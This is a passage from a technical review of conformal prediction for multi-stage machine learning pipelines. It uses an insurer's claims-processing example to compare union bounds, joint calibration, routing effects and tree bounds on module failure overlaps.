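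A defect depends on the worst pair of inputs, however rare that pair is. If £490 and £510 count as equivalent, the decision module's defect is 100%, even if only one claim in a thousand is close to the limit. The insurer can avoid this by putting amounts up to £500 in one class and amounts above £500 in another. Reading £510 as £490 then counts as an extractor failure, and the extractor's developer has to measure how often it happens.

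Measuring defects takes many calls to the model. Suppose the outputs fall into five classes and an auditor wants to measure the difference for 20 pairs of prompts to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Priami's formula gives about 45,000 calls per prompt. Even then, the result covers only the pairs tested, while the theorem requires a limit that holds for all equivalent pairs.

Priami checked the theory on a sorting task without a language model, setting the probabilities of six programs directly and running each on 121 short lists. One prompt had a 5% chance of being read as allowing a program to overwrite its input. This changed the mix of program types by 2.75 points and the checker's verdicts by 0.5 points, both within the 5-point limit. The test does not show whether real models have small defects. Priami cites FormalBench, a benchmark whose results showed substantial instability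 when inputs changed in form but kept their meaning.

### Passing every candidate downstream

The assembler can also keep the upstream module's whole prediction set and run the downstream module on each member. Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, did this for question answering with retrieval, in three steps:

1. The retriever returns every passage that scores well enough. Calibration ensures that the relevant passage is missing with probability at most α₁.
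2. For each passage, a language model writes 30 answers. The method groups answers with the same meaning and keeps the groups that occur often enough. Calibration on questions paired with their relevant passage ensures that the correct answer is missing with probability at most α₂.
3. The system returns all the answers kept for any of the passages.

If the relevant passage is in the retriever's set, one of the runs receives exactly the reference input. Runs on irrelevant passages can add wrong answers to the final set but can't remove the correct one. The correct answer is therefore missing from the final set with probability at most α₁ + α₂.

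The guarantee requires more computation and larger answer sets. The retriever typically returned around 15 passages, so the system sampled about 450 answers per question. With GPT-3.5 and a coverage target of 90%, the final sets contained between 5.9 and 12.6 distinct answers on average, depending on the dataset. When asked who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, the system returned five names, including Judy Garland and the correct answer, James Mason. Li and colleagues searched for the best way to divide the error budget between the two modules, which made the sets 16.2% smaller on average at coverage targets of 80% and 90%.

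The guarantee also assumes that the relevant passage is among the retriever's top 20 and that a correct answer is among the model's 30 samples. The experiments used only questions that met both conditions. For ordinary questions, an assembler would have to add the share that fails either condition to the error bound.

With three candidate clauses and two candidate amounts, the insurer runs the decision module six times. If some runs return "pay" and others return "refuse", the final set contains both decisions, and a clerk has to decide the claim.

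Sets can also become smaller further down a pipeline. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) applies the approach to programs that combine learned modules with ordinary code. UBC's *Specifying Machine Learning Components with Conformal Prediction*, a talk abstract, describes how a conformal set can specify what a learned module may return, and how abstract interpretation, a technique for running a program on sets of values, can carry that set through the code. If the insurer's code sends every loss above £2,000 to an inspector, it treats £4,200 and £2,400 alike, so the doubt about the amount no longer affects that step.

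### Bounding the system's error from module data

When the final output is a number, the assembler can measure how much upstream errors change it. Gong and colleagues' method uses two data sets that need not share any cases. One pairs the system's inputs with the true intermediate values, and the other pairs true intermediate values with the correct final outputs.

Suppose one module estimates the damaged floor area from photographs and a second estimates the repair cost from the area. On the first data set, the insurer runs the cost module on both the estimated area and the true area, and records the difference U between the results. On the second, it runs the cost module on the true area and records its error W. The system's error on any claim is at most U + W, by the triangle inequality. The insurer can't see U and W for the same claim, but it can bound their sum using the result from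 the previous section, which requires only their separate distributions.

The method needs no end-to-end labels, but someone must be able to run the downstream module on the upstream module's outputs. The two data sets must also describe the same population of claims. Gong and colleagues choose the split of the error budget that gives the narrowest interval on the calibration data. The insurer would have to fix the split beforehand to keep an exact finite-sample guarantee.

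Gong and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system and on a real one, in which one model estimates depth in indoor photographs and another predicts how much two views overlap. Each experiment used 500 calibration cases. The table shows coverage at a 90% target, with the average interval width in brackets:

| Calibration data | Simulated system | Indoor photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream module only, reweighted | 74.6% (0.78) | 27.5% (0.33) |
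| End-to-end cases | 89.8% (1.10) | 90.9% (1.14) |
| Separate module data | 99.7% (2.01) | 99.6% (1.50) |
| Separate module data, clustered | 94.5% (1.37) | 90.8% (1.22) |

Without end-to-end cases, the intervals were 83% wider in the simulation and 32% wider for the photographs. The last row comes from a refinement that groups the cases in each data set by their intermediate values, matches each upstream group with the most similar downstream group, and computes a separate bound for each match. The refinement reduced the extra width to 25% in the simulation and 7% for the photographs.

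The clustered version has no coverage proof. Gong and colleagues aimed for about ten cases per group. With ten cases in each of two matched groups, the conformal rank rule gives no finite 90% bound on the sum, however the 10% error allowance is split between them. The evidence for the narrower intervals is therefore only experimental, and coverage fell below 90% when the groups became too small.

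*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) also splits a system's error into upstream and downstream components, partly to identify which stage causes most of it. The method uses a calibration set to choose the weight of each component.

### What unlabelled outputs cannot reveal

Suppose the insurer has millions of the extractor's readings but doesn't know the correct decision for any of them. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) studies a problem of this form. The task is to produce prediction sets for one kind of input, such as colour images, when the labelled calibration data are for another, such as radar images. Unlabelled pairs of images link the two kinds by showing the same place in both.

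Doula proves a limit for any method that has no labels for the new kind of input. If the method guarantees coverage of 1 − α for every possible relation between the new inputs and their K possible labels, then in some case its prediction sets contain at least (1 − α)K labels on average. With 50 policy clauses as the labels and 90% coverage, that is an average of at least 45 clauses per set.

The proof considers a case where the correct label is independent of the input and equally likely to be any of the K labels. A set of 10 clauses out of 50 then contains the correct one with probability 10/50. Coverage therefore equals the average set size divided by K, so coverage of 1 − α requires an average size of at least (1 − α)K.

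But labels wouldn't help in this case either. The input carries no information about the correct answer, so a method with a million labelled examples would need sets just as large. The theorem shows that covering every possible relation requires large sets in the worst case, but not that missing labels are the cause.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, isolate the effect of missing labels. They require coverage for each class separately and construct two situations that look identical without labels. For the insurer, suppose some of the extractor's readings are garbled, and the decision module assigns "pay" a low probability for all of them. No claim with a garbled reading should be paid in the first situation, but many should be in the second. A method that covers payable claims in the second situation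 has to include "pay" in its prediction sets for many garbled readings. It receives the same data in the first situation, so it includes "pay" there too, where it is never correct. The insurer can't distinguish the two situations by collecting more unlabelled readings.

Han and colleagues give an audit that uses labelled cases to set a threshold for each class. For 90% coverage of every class, with 95% confidence overall, finite thresholds require at least 42 labelled cases each of "pay" and "refuse". For 50 clauses, they require at least 73 labelled cases per clause.

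The setting of Doula's theorem closely resembles a module interface. The extractor's test records pair each true amount with a reading, and the decision module's developer has the correct decisions for true amounts. But the theorem allows any relation between readings and correct decisions, and an upstream certificate rules out most such relations. If the reading passed to the decision module equals the true amount on 95% of letters, the argument for exact matches gives a useful bound without new labels.

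The limit also does not apply to the insurer if the true clause and amount are the only things in the letter that affect the correct decision. The insurer can then take a true amount and its reading from one data set, add a correct decision for the same clause and amount from the other, and calibrate on the combined cases. This method fails if, for example, fraudulent letters are both harder to read and more likely to deserve a refusal. The limit can still apply when the upstream module has no certificate, or when its certificate allows errors that nobody tested the downstream module on.

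Doula's own method learns to translate the labelled inputs into the new form, calibrates on the translations, and tightens the threshold according to how much the model's confidence differs between translated and real inputs. This method also relies on an assumption, because its guarantee holds to the extent that this difference reveals any change in the scores of the true labels. Calibrating on the translations alone lost more than one percentage point of coverage in only 11 of 328 test configurations. The correction restored coverage in all 11, with sets 1.82 times as large. The worst case is therefore far from typical, at least for the image datasets that Doula tested.

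### Routing by a calibrated threshold

Many pipelines use one module's confidence to decide which module handles a case next. If the routing threshold came from calibration, a module's certificate may not hold for the cases routed to it.

Baghi (2026), in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition*, gives an extreme example. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and calibration sets a threshold τ so that 90% of true answers score at or below it. The router sends a case to a separate branch if its true answer scores above τ. That branch also accepts only answers that score at or below τ, so it always rejects the true answer. Coverage in the branch is 0%, although it would be 90% in any group of cases defined before calibration. Coverage over all cases is still 90%, but all the failures are in that branch.

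A real router seldom has access to the score of the true answer, so the loss of coverage is usually smaller. On CMU-MOSEI, a benchmark that combines text, audio and video, reusing the threshold for routing lowered coverage from 90.1% to 88.8%. In a synthetic test designed to strengthen the effect, coverage fell as low as 45%.

This also affects modules that nobody has changed. If the extractor's developer recalibrates it and the router uses the new threshold, different letters reach the modules behind the router. Their certificates describe the letters that the old threshold would have sent.

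Baghi proposes two repairs. In the first, the router uses no calibrated thresholds, and each branch is calibrated separately on cases that went through the same routing. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, a branch must answer at least 22 test cases without a mistake. In the second, the developer lists complete routing policies in advance, tests every combination of policy and branch so that all the results hold simultaneously, and then picks a policy. In Baghi's example, this raises the minimum to 71 cases, or 42 if the tests follow a preset order. If a branch fails its test, the system must decline to answer the cases sent to it. Sending them to another module would change what the later branches receive and void their certificates.

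On CMU-MOSEI, with a single threshold for all branches, the worst branch had an error rate of 14.5%, above the 10% limit. With a separate threshold for each branch, the worst rate was 3.4%. An error here means a disagreement with a model that receives all the inputs, and that model is right only about half the time.

Both repairs require running the calibration cases through the upstream modules first. Kotte's joint method already does this, because it scores each module on the output it received from the previous one.

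## How much tighter is a guarantee when the modules are calibrated together?

An insurer that wants its three-module pipeline to fail on at most 10% of letters can use the union bound and limit each module's failure rate to 3.33%. If the modules fail on some of the same letters, the pipeline fails on less than 10%, and the prediction sets are larger than necessary. With raw scores from all three modules on the same labelled letters, the insurer can set the thresholds together and shrink the sets until the pipeline's failure rate reaches 10%.

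The possible gain depends on how much the modules' failures overlap. If the failures are independent, a pipeline calibrated with the union bound fails on 9.67% of letters, so joint calibration can recover only 0.33 percentage points. If the three modules always fail on the same letters, the pipeline fails on 3.33%, and joint calibration can recover up to 6.67 points.

### One threshold for the largest score

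Suppose for now that two modules, the retriever and the extractor, produce comparable scores and use the same threshold q. Both modules succeed on a letter if the true clause and the true amount each score at or below q, that is, if the larger of the two scores is at or below q. The insurer can therefore run the ordinary conformal procedure on the larger score alone.

Here are the scores of the true answers on nine calibration letters:

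| Letter | Retriever | Extractor | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

For α = 0.2, the rank is ceil(0.8 × 10) = 8, and the eighth-smallest value in the last column is 0.58. For a new letter, the retriever returns every clause, and the extractor every amount, that scores 0.58 or less.

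The proof is the one for a single module. The same fixed rule turns each letter into one number, so if the nine letters and the new one are exchangeable, their ten larger scores are exchangeable too. The new letter's larger score therefore falls at or below the eighth calibration score with probability 8/10, and both modules then succeed. For any number of modules,

1 − α ≤ P(all modules succeed) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

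The upper limit requires that no two of the largest scores are equal, but neither limit requires an assumption about how the modules' failures are related. Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, state the result for any fixed rule that reduces several scores to one, and credit it to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues.

Under the union bound, each module gets half of the 20%. The rank is then ceil(0.9 × 10) = 9, so the thresholds are the highest scores in each column, 0.91 and 0.84. Joint calibration lowers both thresholds to 0.58 with the same 80% guarantee, because letter 6, a badly blurred scan, has the highest score in both columns. Allowing a miss on that one letter removes both extreme scores.

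If the extractor's scores on letters 3 and 6 are swapped, each module's own list of scores is unchanged, so the union bound gives the same thresholds as before. But the two highest scores now belong to different letters, and the joint threshold rises to 0.84. The retriever's threshold is then only slightly better than under the union bound, and the extractor's is no better.

Because the largest score is a single number, the Beta law from the first section also applies to it. With 1,000 jointly scored letters, rank 962, the same rank one module would need, guarantees with 95% confidence that the pipeline in use fails on at most 5% of letters.

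To calibrate the modules together, the insurer needs a true answer and a raw score for every module on every calibration letter, and those letters must pass through the pipeline the same way letters will in use.

### Putting the scores on one scale

A shared threshold makes sense only if a given score is about equally unusual for every module. Suppose one module estimates the cost of temporary accommodation and another the cost of rebuilding. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of £100 and £1,000. For 90% joint coverage, with plenty of calibration data, the intervals are:

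| Method | Accommodation | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | ± £196 | ± £1,960 |
| Largest error, unscaled | ± £1,645 | ± £1,645 |
| Largest error, scaled | ± £195 | ± £1,949 |

The rebuilding error is almost always the larger one, so it determines the unscaled threshold. This makes the accommodation interval more than eight times as wide as under the union bound. The 90% guarantee still holds, but joint calibration has made the result worse.

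Sampson and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Multi-Target Hyperrectangles*, aim for balance, where every interval has the same coverage rate. An unbalanced region can be valid but useless, as in the extreme case they describe, where every interval but one is infinitely wide and the last has coverage of exactly 1 − α.

The usual remedy is to divide each module's score by its typical size σₖ before taking the maximum. If the conformal threshold for the scaled maximum is q, module k's threshold is qσₖ. In the last row of the table, this saves £1 and £11 compared with the union bound. The gain is tiny because the errors are independent.

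The insurer should estimate the σₖ from separate letters. If it used the calibration letters, they would influence the scale on which they are later ranked but the new letter would not, so the calibration scores would no longer be exchangeable with the new letter's score. But letters used to estimate the scale can't also be used to set the threshold. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) notes that this can widen the prediction region when calibration data are limited or there are many outputs.

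Fan and Sesia avoid the split. They begin with an ideal procedure that includes the new case's true errors when it estimates the scale, so that the new case has the same influence as the others. Nobody knows those errors in advance, so they derive practical versions that don't need them and still keep the guarantee.

Probabilities need scaling too, even though they all lie between 0 and 1. A score of 0.6 may be common for a retriever choosing among 50 clauses and rare for a module choosing between "pay" and "refuse".

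### An earlier use in robot planning

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the successive steps of a robot's plan. A language model chose each action from a list of options. When the prediction set held more than one option, the robot asked a person to choose.

They scored each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in the correct option at any step, which amounts to taking the largest nonconformity score. Calibration requires complete sequences, but the robot can apply the resulting threshold one step at a time, because a sequence is in the joint set exactly when every step is in its own set.

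The calibration sequences assumed that the robot had acted correctly at every earlier step. This assumption causes no problem in use if the person always answers correctly, because either the robot takes the right action and the next step looks like a calibration case, or the right option was missing and the run has already failed.

In 50 runs of a real robot arm sorting three toy food items, the plan was correct 76% of the time, against a target of 75%. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for a heuristic tuned to the same success rate. Ren and colleagues did not run a version calibrated with the union bound, so these figures don't show how much joint calibration reduced requests for help. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for single-step ones.

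### What PASC measured

Kotte believes PASC is the first method with a formal theorem that reduces joint coverage of several stages to a maximum score. Kotte tested it on a chain of three language modules that find names, link them to database entries and sort them into 18 types. The chain was calibrated for 90% joint coverage on 1,000 sentences of news text and tested on 500 others, with results averaged over five resampled splits. Kotte then applied the same thresholds to 500 sentences each from Twitter and Wikipedia.

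| Calibration | News | Twitter | Wikipedia | Average set size, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each module separately at 90% | 86.5% | 64.8% | 59.0% | 1.083 |
| Union bound | 93.4% | 100% | 100% | 1.083 |
| PASC | 96.4% | 100% | 100% | 1.083 |

Joint calibration is supposed to remove excess coverage. With 1,000 calibration cases and no tied scores, PASC's coverage should average at most 90.1%. In the news results it is 96.4%, further above the target than the union bound's 93.4%, with sets of the same size. Kotte nevertheless presents the higher coverage as an advantage for PASC.

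Tied scores and the lack of scaling probably explain this. PASC applied one threshold to the raw scores, and the third module's scores cluster near 0.01 and 0.77. The threshold was the same on all five splits, and coverage was 96.4% whether the target was 90% or 95%. These results would be expected if the thresholds for both targets fell within a large group of nearly equal scores. A threshold that suits the third module may then be too loose for the first.

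Combining modules also explains less of the 86.5% coverage under separate calibration than it seems to. If three modules each covered 90% and failed independently, their joint coverage would be 72.9%. On the news text, every failure occurred in the fifth of sentences on which the first module was least confident. Separate calibration covered 30% of those sentences, the union bound 67% and PASC 82%. In another check, the first module alone covered 86.0% of test sentences, although Kotte had calibrated it for 90%, so the other two modules added almost no failures of their own.

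The first module probably missed its own target because the original test sentences were harder than the calibration sentences, which would violate exchangeability. When Kotte pooled the two sets and split them again at random 200 times, the module's coverage averaged 90.2%. For a 95% target, coverage was 90.6% on the original split and averaged 95.0% over the random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Harder test sentences would also explain why PASC covered only 76.6% when the target was 80%, and why a union bound with unequal shares, which guarantees 90%, covered 83.4%.

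A more basic problem is that the theorem concerns the score of the true answer, while the scores that Kotte describes use each module's own top answer. For example, one minus the probability of the predicted tag is low whenever the first module is confident, whether or not the tag is right. The coverage figures therefore give the share of sentences on which all three modules were confident enough, and don't show how often they were correct. The 100% on Twitter and Wikipedia means that the thresholds accepted every sentence. The union bound's thresholds did too, so the shifted data show no advantage for joint calibration either.

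A clearer advantage appears with fewer calibration sentences. The table gives joint coverage on news text, with the average set size in brackets:

| Calibration sentences | Union bound | PASC |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96.4% (1.271) | 93.4% (1.122) |
| 500 | 93.9% (1.142) | 93.4% (1.122) |
| 1,000 | 93.4% (1.083) | 96.4% (1.083) |

With 200 calibration sentences, PASC's sets are 12% smaller than the union bound's. The union bound puts each module's threshold at the 195th of 200 scores, so only five scores lie above it and a few unusual sentences can move it a lot. PASC uses the 181st score. The difference in size is under 2% with 500 sentences and disappears with 1,000.

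Kotte also simulated longer chains by adding artificial stages. With six stages, calibrating each one separately at 90% gave about 53% coverage overall, as expected if the stages failed independently, while PASC stayed near 90%. This shows that a long chain needs some correction, but it isn't evidence against the union bound, which would cover 90.4% if six modules failed independently.

### Splitting the final error between two stages

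When only the final output matters and it is a number, joint records allow another kind of calibration. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, by Zhang, Amin and Perakis, splits each final error into parts from the downstream and upstream modules.

Take the modules that estimate floor area and repair cost, and a repair that really costs £5,000. Given the true area, the cost module predicts £4,800. Given the estimated area, it predicts £4,350. The downstream part R₂ is the error with the true area, £200. The final error R is £650, and the upstream part ΔR₁ is the absolute difference between R and R₂, £450. On every case,

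R ≤ ΔR₁ + R₂.

The method of Gong and colleagues in the previous section uses a similar inequality, but its upstream part is the distance between the two predictions. ΔR₁ is never larger than that distance and can be smaller. If the cost module had predicted £5,100 from the estimated area, the two predictions would be £300 apart, but the final error and ΔR₁ would both be only £100. However, computing ΔR₁ requires the input, the true area and the true cost of the same repair, so two unrelated data sets are no longer enough.

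Zhang, Amin and Perakis build an interval around the final prediction in two ways.

1. Take the conformal threshold for ΔR₁ at error level c and the one for R₂ at error level d, and add them. By the union bound, the interval covers the true cost with probability at least 1 − c − d.
2. Take both thresholds at level α, multiply them by weights a and b between 0 and 1, and add the results. With both weights equal to 1, coverage is at least 1 − 2α. Smaller weights give narrower intervals but no automatic guarantee.

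To choose the weights, the method tries a list of pairs on another set of labelled cases. It accepts a pair only if a binomial test, corrected for testing many pairs, shows that the interval misses rarely enough. With probability at least 1 − δ over those cases, the intervals from any accepted pair cover at least 1 − α − τ of new cases, where τ is a tolerance the user picks. If no pair passes, the method gives no interval, which can signal a need to retrain.

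The paper compares this with ordinary conformal prediction on the final error, using a simulated linear system and a 90% target. The table shows coverage, with average interval width in brackets. The row for weighted parts uses no tolerance.

| Method | No shift | Gradual upstream shift | Rapid upstream shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final error only | 89.7% (1.99) | 72.8% (2.37) | 69.1% (2.95) |
| Weighted parts | 94.4% (2.36) | 84.2% (2.99) | 80.4% (3.97) |
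| Gong and colleagues, clustered | 98.9% (3.16) | 92.3% (3.91) | 91.9% (5.92) |

Without a shift, the weighted intervals are 18% wider than the ordinary ones, and the first construction (2.39) is 20% wider. Anyone with complete records can calibrate directly on the final error. The decomposition doesn't improve on that, but it is still much tighter than the method that works from separate data.

When the upstream data shifted, the decomposition lost less coverage than the ordinary intervals did, partly because its intervals were wider, but it still missed the 90% target. With a different setting, it covered 82.3% under the gradual shift at a width of 2.43, barely wider than the ordinary intervals, but produced no interval under the rapid shift. On US used-car prices, an adaptive version followed the 2020 jump better than three other adaptive methods, with intervals 3% to 21% wider on average.

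The decomposition is more useful for diagnosis. If the upstream part of the error grows and the downstream part doesn't, the insurer knows to retrain the floor-area module.

### Regions that trade one score against another

Under the maximum rule, each module's score has the same limit whatever the other modules' scores are, so with two modules, the accepted pairs of scores form a rectangle. A region of another shape could include higher scores from one module when the other's score is low.

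Suppose two clauses score 0.2 and 0.6 on a letter, and two amounts score 0.3 and 0.7. A shared threshold of 0.7 accepts all four combinations. Capping the sum of the two scores at 1.0 rejects the less likely clause paired with the less likely amount, because their scores add up to 1.3. The decision module then has to run on three combinations instead of four.

Ochoa Rivera, Patel and Tewari (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Ensembles*, let the data determine the shape. They divide the calibration cases in two and proceed as follows:

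1. Choose many weighted sums of the scores, with no negative weights.
2. On the first part of the data, find a limit for each sum such that the intended share of cases meets all the limits at once. This fixes the shape of the region.
3. On each case in the second part, compute the ratio of each weighted sum to its limit and keep the largest ratio.
4. Apply the conformal rank rule to these ratios, and multiply all the limits by the result.

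The last two steps are the maximum-score method again, applied to weighted sums instead of single scores.

The shape and the limits must be fitted on separate data. In one regression task with a 95% target, fitting both on the same cases gave 74.5% coverage, while fitting them on separate cases gave 98.4%.

In image classification, with three networks and a 90% target, the method returned 34 labels on average, compared with 120 for the best single network and 69 for averaging the networks' probabilities. But all three networks were predicting the same label, so each one's score helped rule out wrong candidates. In a chain, the retriever's score gives no direct evidence about which amount is right. The experiments don't cover chains, and the gain there could be much smaller.

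Such a region is also harder to use because it contains combinations of a clause and an amount instead of separate lists of clauses and amounts. If a claims handler needs to see only the possible amounts, the insurer has to list every amount that occurs in any accepted combination, which loses much of the gain. Fan and Sesia prefer rectangular regions for this reason.

### When joint calibration gains little

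The maximum-score method removes the identification gap, because the calibration letters show how the failures coincide. That gap is already small if the failures are nearly independent. In the earlier three-module example, the resulting difference in width was about 0.7% for normally distributed errors. Using an imperfect scale, or setting letters aside for a separate scaling set, can easily add more width than that.

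Joint calibration also reduces sampling slack, whether or not the modules' failures overlap. For a 10% failure rate over twenty modules, the union bound allows each module 0.5%, so each needs at least 199 calibration letters for a finite threshold. Calibrating the maximum score across modules takes only nine letters for the whole chain. With nine letters, the threshold is the highest score that any module gave to a true answer, so the sets may be large, but the union bound would give no usable sets. An insurer with a long chain and few labelled letters may therefore gain more from joint calibration than one with a short chain and strongly overlapping failures.

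The guarantee applies only to the set of modules that produced the scores. If the extractor's developer releases a new version, the largest score for any letter may change, and so may the outputs that reach the decision module. The insurer then has to run the labelled letters through the whole pipeline again to compute a new shared threshold, which also changes the retriever's prediction sets even though the retriever itself has not changed.

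## How much do partial joint records recover?

An insurer that can't get the raw scores needed for joint calibration may still have pass/fail records showing how often two modules fail together. These records can lower the failure rate the insurer certifies for the pipeline as it stands.

### Two modules and one overlap

Take a pipeline with only a retriever and an extractor, which fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of letters. The sum p₁ + p₂ counts every letter on which both fail twice. If q₁₂ is the share of such letters (the overlap), then

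P(at least one fails) = p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂.

For two modules, the union bound leaves out only the last term, so it exceeds the true failure rate by exactly the overlap, q₁₂. If each module fails on exactly 5% of letters, the pipeline fails on between 5% and 10%. Knowing that both modules fail on the same 2% of letters would fix the pipeline's rate at 8%.

If the two modules are a redundant pair, q₁₂ is the system's failure rate, so the insurer needs an upper limit on q₁₂ to certify the pair. In a chain, the insurer needs a lower limit on q₁₂ to get credit for the overlap.

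Many studies report the correlation between failures instead. The correlation ρ determines the overlap only in combination with the single failure rates:

q₁₂ = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

A correlation of 0.3 means an overlap of 1.7% if each module fails on 5% of letters, but only 0.3% if each fails on 1%. The correlation is also undefined when one module never failed in the test, because computing it means dividing zero by zero. Li therefore certifies the overlap and uses the correlation only as a description. The overlap is an ordinary probability, so the Clopper-Pearson method applies to it directly.

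### Why subtracting every overlap goes too far

In the first section's example, each of three modules failed on 3.5% of letters and the pipeline failed on 7%. Suppose the retriever and extractor fail together on 1.5% of letters, the extractor and decision module on 1.4%, and the retriever and decision module on 1.2%. The obvious extension of the two-module formula subtracts all three overlaps from the union bound of 10.5%, which gives 6.4%, below the true rate of 7%.

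The error comes from letters on which all three modules fail. Each one adds 3 to the sum of single failures and 3 to the sum of pairwise failures, so subtracting the second sum from the first leaves it uncounted. All three modules fail on 0.6% of letters, which accounts for the missing 0.6 percentage points.

S₁ is the sum of the modules' individual failure rates, and S₂ is the sum, over all pairs of modules, of the rate at which both fail. In S₁ − S₂, a letter with one or two failures counts as 1, a letter with three counts as 0, and a letter with four counts as −2. No letter counts as more than 1, so S₁ − S₂ is a lower bound on the pipeline's failure rate. It can't serve as a certificate, which has to be an upper bound.

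The shortfall grows with the length of the chain. Li considers a risk budget of 10%, split equally among modules whose failures have a pairwise correlation of 0.298. S₁ − S₂ is 6.8% for three modules but below zero for eight, even though each of the eight fails on 1.25% of inputs.

Adding the triple overlaps back gives S₁ − S₂ + S₃, which is exact for three modules and an upper bound for more. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (2025) tightens the lower bound, S₁ − S₂, by adding a lower limit on its shortfall from the true rate. This shortfall is the average number of pairs that can be formed from a letter's failures after the first.

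### Subtracting along a tree

An upper bound that needs only pairwise overlaps has to subtract fewer of them. Draw each module as a point and link pairs of points until all of them are connected, without ever closing a loop. The result is a spanning tree, which has m − 1 links for m modules. For any spanning tree,

P(at least one fails) ≤ S₁ − (the sum of the overlaps on the tree's links).

The proof again considers one letter at a time. A letter on which j modules fail adds j to S₁. The tree has at most j − 1 links among those j modules, since another link would close a loop, so the subtraction removes at most j − 1. Every letter with a failure therefore still counts at least once.

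Hunter proposed this bound in 1976 and Worsley in 1982, as *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) recounts. The best tree has the largest total overlap. Kruskal's algorithm finds it by taking the pairs from largest overlap to smallest and skipping any link that would close a loop. For the insurer's pipeline, it picks the overlaps of 1.5% and 1.4%. Subtracting them lowers the bound from 10.5% to 7.6%, which removes 2.9 of the 3.5 percentage points by which the union bound exceeded the true rate.

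*Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) compares Hunter's tree bound with two simpler ones. Kounias's bound uses only the overlaps between one module and each of the others, and Kwerel's uses only the totals S₁ and S₂. Neither is ever lower than Hunter's. Suppose a chain has four modules that each fail on 5% of inputs. Modules 1 and 2 fail together on 3% of inputs, as do modules 3 and 4, and no other failures overlap. Hunter's bound can include both pairs, which gives 14%. Kounias's can include only one pair, which gives 17%, and Kwerel's also gives 17%.

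The navigation paper also computes a version of the bound that links each step only to the next. The insurer could do the same with neighbouring modules. For a chain of twenty modules, this takes 19 pairwise overlaps instead of the 190 needed to search for the best tree. The bound is still valid, but it may be looser.

Evidence that any two modules fail independently of each other lowers the bound only slightly when failures are rare. For three modules that each fail on 5% of letters, the bound falls from 15% to 14.5%. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) proves that the tree bound is the best possible under pairwise independence, and that the union bound is at most 4/3 of the tree bound. Two independent modules that each fail half the time reach this ratio, with a union bound of 100% and a true rate of 75%.

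### What pairs leave open

For three or more modules, single failure rates and overlaps don't determine how often the system fails. Li demonstrates this with two invented systems. In both, each of three modules fails on 50% of inputs and each pair fails together on 27%. The table shows how 100 inputs divide up:

| Modules that fail | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 4 |
| One | 0 | 69 |
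| Two | 69 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | 27 |

In both system A and system B, each of the three modules fails on 50 of 100 inputs, and each pair of modules fails together on 27. An insurer who has only these single and pairwise counts can't tell the systems apart. Yet the share of inputs on which at least one module fails is 73% in system A and 96% in system B.

Independent failures would give 87.5%, which lies between the two. Every pair of modules in both systems has a correlation of 0.08, so positive correlation between all pairs doesn't guarantee that a chain is safer than it would be under independence. Li proves that a stronger condition, called association, does guarantee this, but pairwise records can't establish that it holds. Association requires that two quantities are never negatively correlated if both can only rise as more modules fail.

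For three modules, the only missing number is the share t of inputs on which all three fail, because the failure rate is S₁ − S₂ + t. Its possible values follow from the fact that no group of inputs can have a negative share:

- Modules 1 and 2 fail without module 3 on a share q₁₂ − t, so t can't exceed q₁₂ or, by the same argument, either of the other overlaps.
- Module 1 fails alone on a share p₁ − q₁₂ − q₁₃ + t, so t is at least q₁₂ + q₁₃ − p₁. Modules 2 and 3 set similar limits, and t can't be negative.
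- No module fails on a share 1 − S₁ + S₂ − t, so t can't exceed 1 − S₁ + S₂.

Any t within these limits is possible, so the range of failure rates can't be narrowed without more information. In Li's example, t lies between 4% and 27%, which gives failure rates from 73% to 96%, with Systems A and B at the two extremes.

For the insurer's pipeline, t lies between 0 and 1.2%, so the failure rate is between 6.4% and 7.6%. The upper end equals the tree bound, as it does for any three modules, so no method that uses only single rates and pairwise overlaps can improve on that bound in the three-module case. The true rate is 7%, which is 0.6 points lower, and this identification gap would remain even with unlimited pairwise testing.

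The range is never wider than the smallest overlap, so pairwise records leave little uncertainty about a three-module chain if at least one pair of modules rarely fails together. The uncertainty in Li's example is large because the modules fail so often.

Knowing how often modules fail together helps even more in a system that relies on redundancy. In the vote from section two, three extractors are each wrong on 5% of letters, and the result can be bad only if at least two of them are wrong. That happens on a share S₂ − 2t of letters, which is at most S₂, where S₂ is the sum of the three pairwise overlaps and t is the share on which all three are wrong. If each pair is wrong together on 0.25% of letters, the vote goes wrong on at most 0.75%, compared with a bound of 7.5% from the certificates alone.

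### From overlaps to a certificate

So far we have assumed exact rates, but the insurer has to estimate them. Li's certificate computes an upper confidence limit on each module's failure rate and a lower confidence limit on each overlap, and puts them into the tree bound. If the insurer divides the allowed 5% chance of error among all the limits, they hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The insurer can then look at the data before choosing the tree, because the bound holds for every tree simultaneously.

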